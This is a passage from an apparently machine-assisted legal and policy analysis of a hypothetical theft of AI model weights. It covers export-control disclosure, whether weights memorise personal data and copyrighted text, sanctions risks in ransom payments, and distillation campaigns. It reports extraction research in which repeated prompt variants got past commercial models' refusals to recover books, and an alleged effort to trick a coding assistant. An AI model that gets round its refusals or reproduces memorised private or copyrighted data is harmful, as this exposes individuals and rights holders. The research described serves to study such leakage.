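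Disclosure carries risks. It brings no immunity, and BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department. A detailed account of what managers knew about weak security would also help customers and state attorneys general who are suing the developer, if they can obtain it. A false or misleading statement in the account would be a new violation.

Disclosure also affects what the developer may do with the weights. A company that discloses a violation knows that one may have occurred, so section 764.2(e) could stop it from storing or using the item. The item is probably the copy that went abroad, not the original in California, but the rule was designed for goods and does not address a file that exists in both places. When the developer makes the disclosure, it can ask BIS for permission by sending a separate signed letter to the Office of Exporter Services with a copy of the disclosure. It should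 do this before its investigators download the leaked copy to compare it with the original. Bringing an item back to the United States requires only a notice, though bringing back a file achieves very little.

Disclosure under ITAR works similarly but is sometimes compulsory. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of the State Department's 2021 guidance, disclosure is not typically required, but a company that discloses a violation should do so immediately after discovering it. Torres Trade Law notes that certain violations must be disclosed. Of these, transfers to China and other proscribed countries are the most likely to matter after a theft. The full account is due within 60 days, a third of the time BIS allows.

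Most developers would do better to report the theft promptly as victims and add a self-disclosure only if there is a serious question about their own conduct. A company that discloses as a precaution takes on months of work and creates a damaging record, perhaps over an export that needed no licence.

### The invented leak under the law of 2025 and 2026

If the contractor copied the weights on 1 June 2025, the transfer violated the EAR wherever the server was, because ECCN 4E091 then required an export licence for every destination and its exception covered only companies. The developer was a victim unless it knew what was happening. The government had promised not to enforce the rule and made no exception for thieves, so prosecutors would have had to rely mainly on trade-secret law.

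The entry did not cover published weights, or closed models weaker than the best published one. If the stolen file had counted as published once it was posted publicly on 11 June 2025, closed models weaker than it would also have fallen outside the entry. A rival's closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might have needed an export licence on 10 June and none on 12 June. BIS presumably did not intend a theft from one company to lift the controls on another's model, which is some reason to doubt the literal reading.

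Now suppose the contractor copies the weights on 10 December 2026, when they are most likely EAR99. If the server is in Germany and the contractor knows of no forbidden recipient or use, the transfer is an export but does not violate the EAR. The contractor has still committed theft, but the developer has nothing to disclose to BIS. If the server is in North Korea, the contractor has violated the EAR, which again raises the question of whether the developer is also responsible.

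The posting on 20 December changes little for most downloaders, who would need no export licence whether or not the stolen file legally counts as published. Its status would matter far more if BIS later created a new control on model weights. The new control would not apply to copies already in circulation if the file counts as published. Otherwise, a hobbyist who had lawfully downloaded the weights might need an export licence to send them to a friend abroad.

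### What would settle the two questions

BIS could resolve most of the doubt about theft by publishing guidance. It has already said that the hacker, not the unwitting victim, is responsible. The guidance would also need to cover how much a company must know before its neglect counts as permission, and whether a company has exported whatever its AI agents send abroad. A settlement with a developer after a leak would show how BIS applies the rule, but it would bind only that developer.

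The question about publication is harder to settle informally. A developer can't just ask BIS, because under the EAR nobody may rely on a BIS advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. BIS would have to amend the definition, or a court would have to interpret it, perhaps in a case against a mirror site.

A short amendment could say that material is published only if someone with the right to release it did so. But downloaders often can't tell who had that right, and the definition also covers leaked documents that newspapers might print. A requirement that the person knew the release was unauthorised, like the one the State Department proposed in 2015, would protect most innocent downloaders. Newspapers usually know when a document has leaked, so they would still have grounds for a First Amendment challenge.

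## Do weights contain the data they were trained on?

If the California developer's weights contain personal data, the theft of the 2 TB file is itself a personal data breach, and the developer may owe the European notices for the weights as well as the archive. If the weights contain a songwriter's lyrics or a novelist's chapters, everyone who uploads or downloads the file may be copying those works. Neither consequence follows if the weights contain only general patterns of language.

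Experiments indicate that large language models keep a few texts almost word for word and nothing recognisable of most others. Regulators and courts disagree about what that means in law.

### How training fixes a passage

A language model learns by predicting text. Each adjustment to its weights makes the real next token in a passage slightly more likely. Most of these adjustments blend into general knowledge of grammar, facts and style. But if the same passage keeps appearing, repeated adjustments make each token nearly certain given the tokens before it, and anyone who types the opening may then get the rest of the passage.

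*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. *Memorisation* means that the weights hold a piece of training data in some form. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce it. Researchers usually measure memorisation by attempting extraction, so they can miss text that is in the weights but hard to extract.

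Researchers generally count a match only if it is at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) long, because an exact match of that length is very unlikely to be luck. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 50 per cent, it has about one chance in 1,000 trillion of producing a particular run of 50 tokens. At 90 per cent per token the chance is about 0.5 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 60 per cent.

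Repetition in the training data affects memorisation most. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) cites earlier research that found duplicates strongly increase memorisation, which is why developers try to remove them. Bigger models also tend to memorise more, but models of similar size can differ widely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) could extract about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, in short pieces, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They got about 4 per cent from a DeepSeek model of similar size and about 6 per cent from an Alibaba one.

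Fine-tuning can add to the problem. A model tuned on a small set of records, such as those of the invented developer's insurance customer, may memorise some of them. Further tuning on other material can also bring back text that the model memorised earlier but had stopped producing.

### What researchers have recovered

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books, in more than 3,000 experiments. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated its chance of producing exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the chance was at least one in 1,000.

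Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. On average, even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of sampled passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books in its training data, but memorisation varied widely between books. About 91 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book lay in passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing. For *Sandman Slim*, by a writer who sued Meta, the figure was under 0.4 per cent. When researchers gave the model the first few words of *Harry Potter*, they recovered a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

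They also ran the test on books published after the model was trained. In one such novel, the test found only the copyright notice and some popular quotations, which makes the positive results much more convincing.

A closed model's interface gives less protection than one might expect. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried 13 books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for a continuation and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers varied the request until one version worked. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book were:

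| Model | Attempts needed to get past the refusal | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. The researchers also chose mainly books they already knew Llama had memorised.

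Private information usually appears in training data far less often than famous novels do, so novels are a poor guide to it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021. Its training data included emails that US regulators had made public from Enron, a failed energy company. Given 5,000 nearly empty prompts, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appeared in those emails. The researchers had to check each address the model produced, because a model asked for an address will almost always write something that looks like one.

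*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) tested whether a model could match 757 names from the Enron emails to the right addresses. Further fine-tuning raised its success rate from 27.0 to 77.7 per cent, but the same method recovered only 2.0 per cent when names and addresses were paired at random. This suggests much of the improvement depended on the resemblance between people's names and their addresses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) deals with the same problem by controlling for clues in the prompt, since a correct answer may be a good guess if a company forms every address from the employee's first and last names.

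Some of the largest published figures are unreliable. Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Cooper points out that it counted matches of only five words, after giving the model detailed summaries of the text it was supposed to recall. For a book split into 300 excerpts, the researchers would have generated 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, and pooled all the matches. They ran no control on books the model could not have seen. Cooper objects to the size of the claim, but accepts that the paper recovered some genuine passages of hundreds of words and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text.

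Earlier work is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 researchers used a simple repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT output training data, and in 2024 others used fine-tuning to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from it.

### What holding the weights adds

A developer can limit how many questions users of its service ask, or withdraw the model. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that by late November 2025 Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface.

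Someone with a leaked copy faces no such limits, and can also read the exact probability of every token and choose how the model selects each one. Cooper and colleagues needed control over token selection to extract *Harry Potter* from Llama in a way that anyone with the same file could repeat. Someone with a leaked copy can also fine-tune it without the developer noticing.

Extraction methods improve over time, which also helps whoever holds the weights. A file that passes every test in December 2026 may fail one in 2029. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that regular retesting can't correct a release that nobody can withdraw.

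The difference is smaller for some attacks. Brännvall and colleagues observe that the best-established methods of *membership inference* (working out whether a record was in the training data) use only a model's outputs. A patient user can also extract a lot of training data through an interface, as happened with the commercial models.

### What a test can't show about one person

Suppose a patient asks whether the leaked weights contain her diagnosis. The developer can prompt the model with the words that came before the diagnosis in the training data. If the model produces the diagnosis, and neither clues in the prompt nor what is typical of similar patients can explain it, that is good evidence of memorisation. If the model doesn't produce it, the weights may still contain it.

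Even a test on many people can miss thousands whose data can be extracted. If the developer tests 1,000 people chosen at random from 10 million in the training data and recovers nothing, it can be 95 per cent confident that the method would work on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the 10 million, which could still be about 30,000 people. Data about people with unusual records is often the easiest to extract, and an average over everyone doesn't show their higher risk.

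Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to treat extraction tests like laboratory measurements. A tester would first try the method on models with a known amount of leakage, then report the smallest amount the method can detect, its bias and its uncertainty. This is reasonable, because without those figures readers can't tell whether a test that found no leakage was careful or careless.

### Hamburg and the European board

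The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) took the clearest position in favour of developers, concluding that language models store no personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record how such fragments tend to follow one another. The paper's main argument was that neither the fragments nor those relationships are information about a particular person. On this view, data protection law does not apply to storing a model on a server and would not apply to losing one. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

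In response to the extraction experiments, the Hamburg authority also argued that, under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. It said that attacks on models require expertise and, to confirm the results, access to the training data, and that they may also break German law.

The argument from tokens is weaker now than when it was made. A filing system that split every name into syllables would still hold names if the right request reliably reassembled them. The Hamburg authority was right that nobody can reconstruct a whole training set from a model, but the Llama experiment showed that someone can reconstruct particular documents. The authority's argument about effort is stronger for a model behind an interface than for a leaked one.

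Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected any general rule that models do or do not contain personal data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data, even though they represent it mathematically. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about any individual, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must take account of the means that the developer "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to extract it. They should also consider direct access to the model, its unintended disclosure, and third parties who were never supposed to have it.

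A leak can therefore change the result even though the weights stay the same. The EDPB says that a model open only to employees may need less testing than one that anybody can download. Once someone posts the hypothetical file, the developer can no longer rely on passwords and filters to show that extraction is unlikely.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October, make this more explicit. They assess anonymity separately for each relevant party, so the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The draft cites a case about an EU press release, in which the court considered what investigative journalists could work out because they were among the release's intended readers. Leaked weights on a public site also reach people with unusual skills. The developer still has the training data, so it can check the model's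 output against that data more easily than anyone else.

A developer could use the Hamburg reasoning to argue that extraction from stolen weights is unlawful and so doesn't count when deciding whether the data is anonymous. But the result would be odd, because a theft would help to make the stolen data anonymous. The argument also fits badly with the EDPB's instruction to consider unintended recipients. The EDPB's approach is safer for a developer to follow, because the board can issue a binding decision if a national authority departs from such an opinion.

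The law firm VISCHER takes a narrower view, which may describe most models best. Its *Language models with and without personal data* argues that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they appeared often in its training data, and that the prompt gives access to them. Those details would mostly concern well-known people and already be public. A leak would then be a personal data breach, but often a minor one, unless the model had also memorised rarer and more sensitive records.

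Since January 2025, California's general privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind that change, had found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. But the state's breach-notice law covers a narrower list of data, so the change doesn't by itself require a notice about leaked weights.

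### Munich and London

Two courts reached apparently opposite answers on copyright within a week of each other in November 2025, largely because the claimants set out to prove different things.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music-rights society GEMA complained that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts reproduced the lyrics largely intact. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary of the case, OpenAI replied that its models stored statistical knowledge, not texts, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on copyright. It found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models, as translated by Taylor Wessing (2025), and held that the details of how memorisation works made no difference.

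Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the tokens of the memorised lyrics often had probabilities close to 100 per cent, which supported this finding. The court also refused to apply the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. It accepted that the exception could cover copies made while preparing the training data, but not a lasting copy inside the finished model. The judgment was not final and was under appeal in January 2026.

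In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, Getty accepted during the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about training. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty did not contend that the weights contained its photographs. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty said this was unnecessary, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

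The High Court disagreed. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" under British copyright law, but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. On the evidence before her, she found that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's works (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026).

A judge could accept both decisions without contradiction. The Munich court had evidence that particular models reproduced particular lyrics, while the claimant in London did not try to show anything similar. If a British publisher proved that a language model could reproduce most of a novel, the test in *Getty* might well help the publisher's case.

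Getty's appeal could make memorisation irrelevant in Britain. If Getty wins, weights could be infringing copies because of how a company trained them, even if nobody could recover an image from them. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, as Tobitt (2025) reports. The case was still pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

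American courts have mostly not decided whether weights are copies of the works they were trained on. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyse the question, as Taylor Wessing points out. US copyright law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which people can perceive it, with a machine if necessary. That definition is a fairly good fit for a file that can reproduce *Harry Potter*. But the developer could argue that keeping such a copy is *fair use*, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses.

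### The test before the notice

The invented developer confirms the theft on Sunday 13 December, so its notice about the archive is due on Wednesday. It has until then to decide whether the notice should also cover the weights.

The developer should first test the data of the people most likely to suffer harm, not a random sample. It should start with the insurer's records, because they may include unpublished medical claims and the developer trained on them late and in a small set. It should then test personal details that appeared many times in the main training data, followed by some unusual records. For each, it should give the original weights the text that precedes the sensitive part and calculate the chance that the model produces that part. It should switch off all filters, since the thief's copy has none.

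Processing ten thousand records of 100 tokens each for this test, a million tokens in total, would cost less than $5 at the price RAND gave for 2024. Staff time is the larger cost. Staff need to run the same test on records that were not in the training data, such as claims the insurer did not supply, to find out how often the model produces correct details by chance. They should also repeat the test after fine-tuning the model further, as someone who downloaded it might.

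If the model reproduces a real patient's diagnosis and the controls show that this was not a guess, the developer should report the weights as well as the archive. It may also have to warn the patient directly. If the model reproduces only politicians' published office addresses, the weights contain personal data, but the leak probably creates little extra risk.

A test that finds no training data in the weights is harder to use as evidence. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A developer that claims the weights are anonymous must also be able to document why. A regulator will put little trust in a test that the developer designed hurriedly after the leak. The developer would be in a much stronger position if it had tested the model before the leak and kept the results. If it has since deleted the training data, it may be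 unable to run a proper test.

### The mirror site

Suppose a hobbyist in Frankfurt puts the leaked file on a public server. Under the Munich ruling, storing the file would reproduce any protected lyrics the model had memorised, and offering it for download could be a further infringement of the songwriters' rights. Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the nine songs' lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. That order binds only OpenAI, but GEMA could ask for a similar one against the hobbyist.

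GEMA would still have to prove that the leaked model had memorised its songs. The leak would make that easier, because GEMA's experts could examine the weights instead of arguing with the developer over access.

A mirror in Manchester would be safer under the current English ruling, at least until someone extracted a protected work from the weights. The leak still changes the legal position of British users. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only in the downloadable version, because the web version runs on servers abroad. The developer in this example may likewise have served British customers from California without importing its weights. The mirror's operator, by contrast, would be distributing them in the UK, and would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that they were an infringing copy.

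In the United States, Cooper and colleagues suggest that if a model is a copy of a book it has memorised, a million downloads could be a million infringing distributions. Damages would not multiply with the number of downloads, because the statutory maximum is $150,000 per infringed work. A mirror site would also have a weaker claim to fair use than the developer, which can argue that it used books to create something new, while the mirror only redistributes the result.

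If a leaked model can recite a novel, the novel's publisher could send the host a takedown notice with a stronger legal basis than the developer would have, because the developer's copyright in its weights is doubtful. The developer might welcome the removal but would hesitate to ask for it, since the same evidence would show that its original file contains the novel too.

### What would settle it

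An independent tester can gather evidence on whether a model's weights contain a particular book or song. The tester would need the original weights, long passages of output that match the work and could not have come from the prompt, and control tests on text the model never saw. The tester should also report the number of attempts, because a court may blame the developer for a passage that appears on request but the user for one that takes 5,000 tries.

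No extraction test can prove that a particular person's data is absent from the weights. A developer can get closer by using *differential privacy*, a training method that adds random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the weights. The limit holds against any attack invented later, which makes it useful for leaked weights that nobody can recall. But strict limits often make large models too inaccurate to be useful, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how strict a limit must be.

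Resolving the legal disagreement will take court rulings and regulatory guidance as well as experiments. The Court of Appeal in London can decide whether an infringing copy must contain the work, and the German appeal courts can decide whether memorised lyrics are a reproduction. The EDPB's draft guidelines leave unclear whether regulators should test a model's weights or only its answers, which the final version could explain. It could also say how small the chance of extraction must be to count as "insignificant" when a model has a trillion weights and its training data includes millions of people.

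## When sanctions apply to a leak

Sanctions law restricts dealings with particular people, groups and countries, so a leaked file's contents matter much less than they do in deciding whether the leak is a data breach or a copyright infringement. If OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, has blocked someone, an American generally may not send that person weights, money or cloud storage. This applies to a blocked person in Berlin even if the file is classed as EAR99 and needs no export licence for Germany.

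OFAC's blocking also covers any company at least half owned by blocked persons, even if OFAC hasn't named it. BIS has suspended its own similar rule, so an unlisted subsidiary can be off limits under sanctions but not under export controls.

### Paying a ransom

A thief who has copied a model can threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays. The theft is unlikely to put the developer in breach of sanctions, but paying the thief can. OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) explains that civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine an American who had no reason to know that the recipient was blocked. Blocked groups include Evil Corp, a Russian criminal organisation, and the Lazarus Group, which North Korea sponsors. OFAC has also published some blocked persons' cryptocurrency addresses, but a criminal can create a new one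 in seconds.

Insurers, banks and incident-response firms that help a victim pay face the same risk. OFAC can permit a payment by issuing a licence, which is separate from an export licence or a use licence, but it reviews applications to pay a ransom with a presumption of denial.

A victim can reduce the risk by reporting quickly. If a company, on its own initiative, makes a full report to law enforcement or CISA as soon as possible after discovering the attack, OFAC treats the report as a voluntary self-disclosure of any sanctions violation. Continued cooperation and good security before the attack also count in the company's favour. BIS gives no such credit for a report to another agency.

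This credit can be worth millions of dollars. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was the greater of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so a $20 million ransom could have brought a fine of $40 million. Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC reserves fines of that size for egregious cases, mainly those involving wilful or reckless conduct, and halves the starting figure if the company disclosed the violation. In non-egregious cases, the starting figure for the same payment was about $378,000, or half that with disclosure. OFAC does not appear to have publicly fined any ransomware victim for paying.

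The advisory doesn't have the force of law, and OFAC wrote it for ransomware attacks, in which criminals usually encrypt the victim's files. Someone who steals weights doesn't need to encrypt anything. Strict liability applies in both cases, but a call to the FBI is less certain to earn the same credit after a simple theft, so the developer should also contact OFAC.

Some of OFAC's advice, such as keeping offline backups, is also less useful after a theft of weights. Backups let a hospital refuse to pay to recover its records, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy. It would be paying for a promise to delete the stolen copy, and it couldn't check that the promise was kept.

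### Buyers, brokers and hosts

If OFAC has blocked the thief, an American who buys the weights from them violates sanctions, even if the buyer is a security firm trying to recover the file for the developer. OFAC may be unable to fine a foreign broker who arranges the sale, but it can block the broker too. In September 2021 it blocked SUEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had handled the proceeds of at least eight kinds of ransomware.

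An American host that finds it is storing a blocked person's files must freeze the account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. This can conflict with the developer's request to take the weights down and hand over the evidence, because the host generally can't transfer or dispose of blocked property without OFAC's permission. The host should be able to cut off public access immediately, but it would be wise to contact OFAC before erasing the account or giving anyone its contents.

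Most people who later download the file deal with a hosting site and pay nobody. But if the blocked thief runs the server, the downloader may be receiving a service from a blocked person. The exemption for informational materials might protect the downloader if weights qualify for it.

### Building on a listed company's model

A company may also rely on a model whose supplier is later added to a government list. The consequences depend on which list. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to the supplier, while blocking sanctions cover nearly every dealing with it.

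| What an American firm wants to do | Supplier on the Entity List | Supplier blocked by OFAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for access to the supplier's model | Generally allowed | Forbidden |
| Send the supplier unpublished weights | Export licence usually needed | Forbidden |
| Download the supplier's free open-weight model | Allowed | Unsettled |
| Keep using a copy it already has | Allowed | Probably allowed, but unsettled |

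The first column describes Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Americans may still download its open models.

The answers in the second column are less certain because a blocked company might have a legal interest in a model it gives away, for instance under the use licence that comes with the file. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that blocking Chinese AI companies would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on those companies' open models. OFAC could answer most of them with a *general licence*, which permits a whole class of dealings without individual applications.

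### Sanctions against the thief

The US government can also sanction whoever took or used the weights. Its main tool is Executive Order 13694, signed in 2015. The order lets the Treasury block the property of people responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad, and of people or companies abroad that knowingly receive or use trade secrets stolen by cyber-enabled means. The theft must pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. Since an amendment in June 2025, the order applies only to foreign persons, so the government would have to prosecute an American contractor rather than sanction them.

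The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 covers foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft poses a similar threat. It does not require a cyberattack, so it could apply if someone bribed an employee to take a disk out of the building. The President must block the property of an individual found responsible and bar them from the United States. For a company, the President must choose at least five of twelve sanctions, which range from blocking its property to banning it from US government contracts. The President can waive the sanctions in the national interest.

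BIS can add a company to the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, without showing that anyone stole a trade secret. This standard is the easiest of the three to meet, but the listing has the weakest effect.

### Operation Zero

The nearest precedent for stolen weights is a case about stolen hacking tools. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an Australian named Peter Williams stole eight *exploits*, techniques for breaking into software through its flaws, from his employer, an American defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025. All eight were "zero-day" exploits, which rely on flaws that have no fix. Matrix LLC, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits under the trade name Operation Zero, acquired them. It openly advertised the Russian government as one of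 its customers.

On 24 February 2026 the Treasury imposed sanctions under Executive Order 13694, and the State Department imposed sanctions under the 2022 Act for the first time, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. The State Department designated Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury blocked the same three and four others, according to King & Spalding's *US sanctions foreign companies and executive for brokering trade secrets* (2026).

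The case resembles a leak of weights because an insider copied files that were valuable for what they could do, the employer kept the originals, and the buyer was abroad. The government prosecuted Williams, who pleaded guilty in October 2025, and used sanctions against a broker it could not easily arrest. It could do the same if the hypothetical contractor sold the 2 TB file to a foreign company.

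Treasury would have more to prove in a case about leaked model weights, however. The tools stolen in the Operation Zero case were for the exclusive use of the US government and some allies, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*, so the threat to national security was obvious. The threat would be nearly as obvious for a model that is very good at hacking, but not for one that mainly writes marketing copy. The Operation Zero sanctions also came after the thefts had ended and could not bring the exploits back.

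### Copying a model through questions

Most of the debate in 2026 about sanctions and AI has concerned distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers, without taking the weights. In September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

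The companies allegedly got round regional bans by sending questions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

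Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But both came out in August 2025 or later, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on.

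The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. A month earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that distillation explains less of their progress than many in Washington believe, and that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in training method. The advisory contains too little public evidence to settle the disagreement.

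A developer has more defences against distillation than against the use of stolen weights. If it detects distillation, it can close accounts, limit questions or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter its model's answers. These defences appear to be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a source who said Z.AI had delayed its next flagship model partly because of them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that better defences would make distilled models unreliable. These defences would not affect someone who had stolen the weights, because they would already have the whole model.

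The government could use Executive Order 13694 or the 2022 Act with much more confidence against a company that used stolen weights than against one that copied a model through its answers. Trade-secret law suits unpublished weights well, but a model's answers are harder to call secret because the developer sells them to millions of customers. Fedasiuk replies that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which a rival can extract only by asking questions on a huge scale, and that access is paid, limited and subject to terms. This argument is plausible where a company used hundreds of fake accounts, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did, but it is untested.

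### Threats and bills without listings

Congress has considered a bill specifically on distillation, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously supported it in April, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models. The government would publish their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A committee of officials would then vote on adding each company to the Entity List, and the President could choose to block the company's property.

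The administration has threatened more action than it has taken. In June it held off adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States might sanction Chinese models over intellectual property theft (Stanciuc, 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*).

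By mid-October BIS had listed no company for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A bipartisan bill that month proposed only meetings with industry and federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to list the companies. The Commerce Department's chip rule of 19 November applies whether or not a company has copied anything.

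### Deterrence and its costs

Supporters of sanctions argue that Chinese companies gain a great deal from copying American models and lose almost nothing if caught. Just Security's essay says that developers' own defences can't change this, and that a public list backed by optional sanctions would give the government something to bargain with, since companies that stopped copying could avoid punishment. Fedasiuk points out that sanctions could also cost a company its Western business customers, whom Chinese developers are trying hard to win.

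Z.AI had been on the Entity List for well over a year when, according to the agencies, it finished extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and other models, which gives some reason to doubt that listing deters copying. Full blocking sanctions would hurt such a company much more, but they would also hurt people who copied nothing. Cloud providers would have to screen customers, and a start-up that had built its product on a free Chinese model would need a lawyer to find out whether it could keep selling that product. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

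Proof is also a problem. Fedasiuk supports sanctions but worries that most of the evidence has come from the companies complaining of theft, and wants an independent body to verify it first. The September advisory puts the government's authority behind the theft claims but does not publish the underlying records.

The case for sanctions is stronger for stolen weights, because the developer has no technical defence left once the file is stolen, and a match between two files is much better evidence than a pattern of suspicious questions. Sanctions would work best against a company that wants to sell a service based on the stolen model. They would do little to a spy agency or to a gang that is already blocked. If the government blocks a company that has released an open model built from stolen weights, it should simultaneously issue a general licence for people who downloaded the model innocently.

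### EU and UK rules

Since 2019, the EU has been able to freeze the assets of those responsible for cyberattacks and forbid anyone in the EU to make funds available to them. The attack must have a significant effect and threaten the EU or a member state, for instance through its critical infrastructure, essential services or classified information. Stealing a private company's weights might not qualify. A victim who pays a listed group faces less legal risk than in the United States, because the EU regulation excludes liability for people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it.

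The UK has a similar cyber sanctions regime and has moved closer to the American approach to liability. Since June 2022, its sanctions office has been able to impose civil fines without showing that the payer knew or suspected the payment breached sanctions, though a criminal conviction still requires this. Like OFAC, the office treats a prompt report to law enforcement as a reason for leniency.

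### A ransom demand in the invented case

Suppose the developer receives an anonymous email on Monday 14 December 2026, the day after confirming the theft. The sender threatens to publish the weights and the transcripts unless the developer pays $20 million in cryptocurrency by Saturday. The payment address does not match any on OFAC's list.

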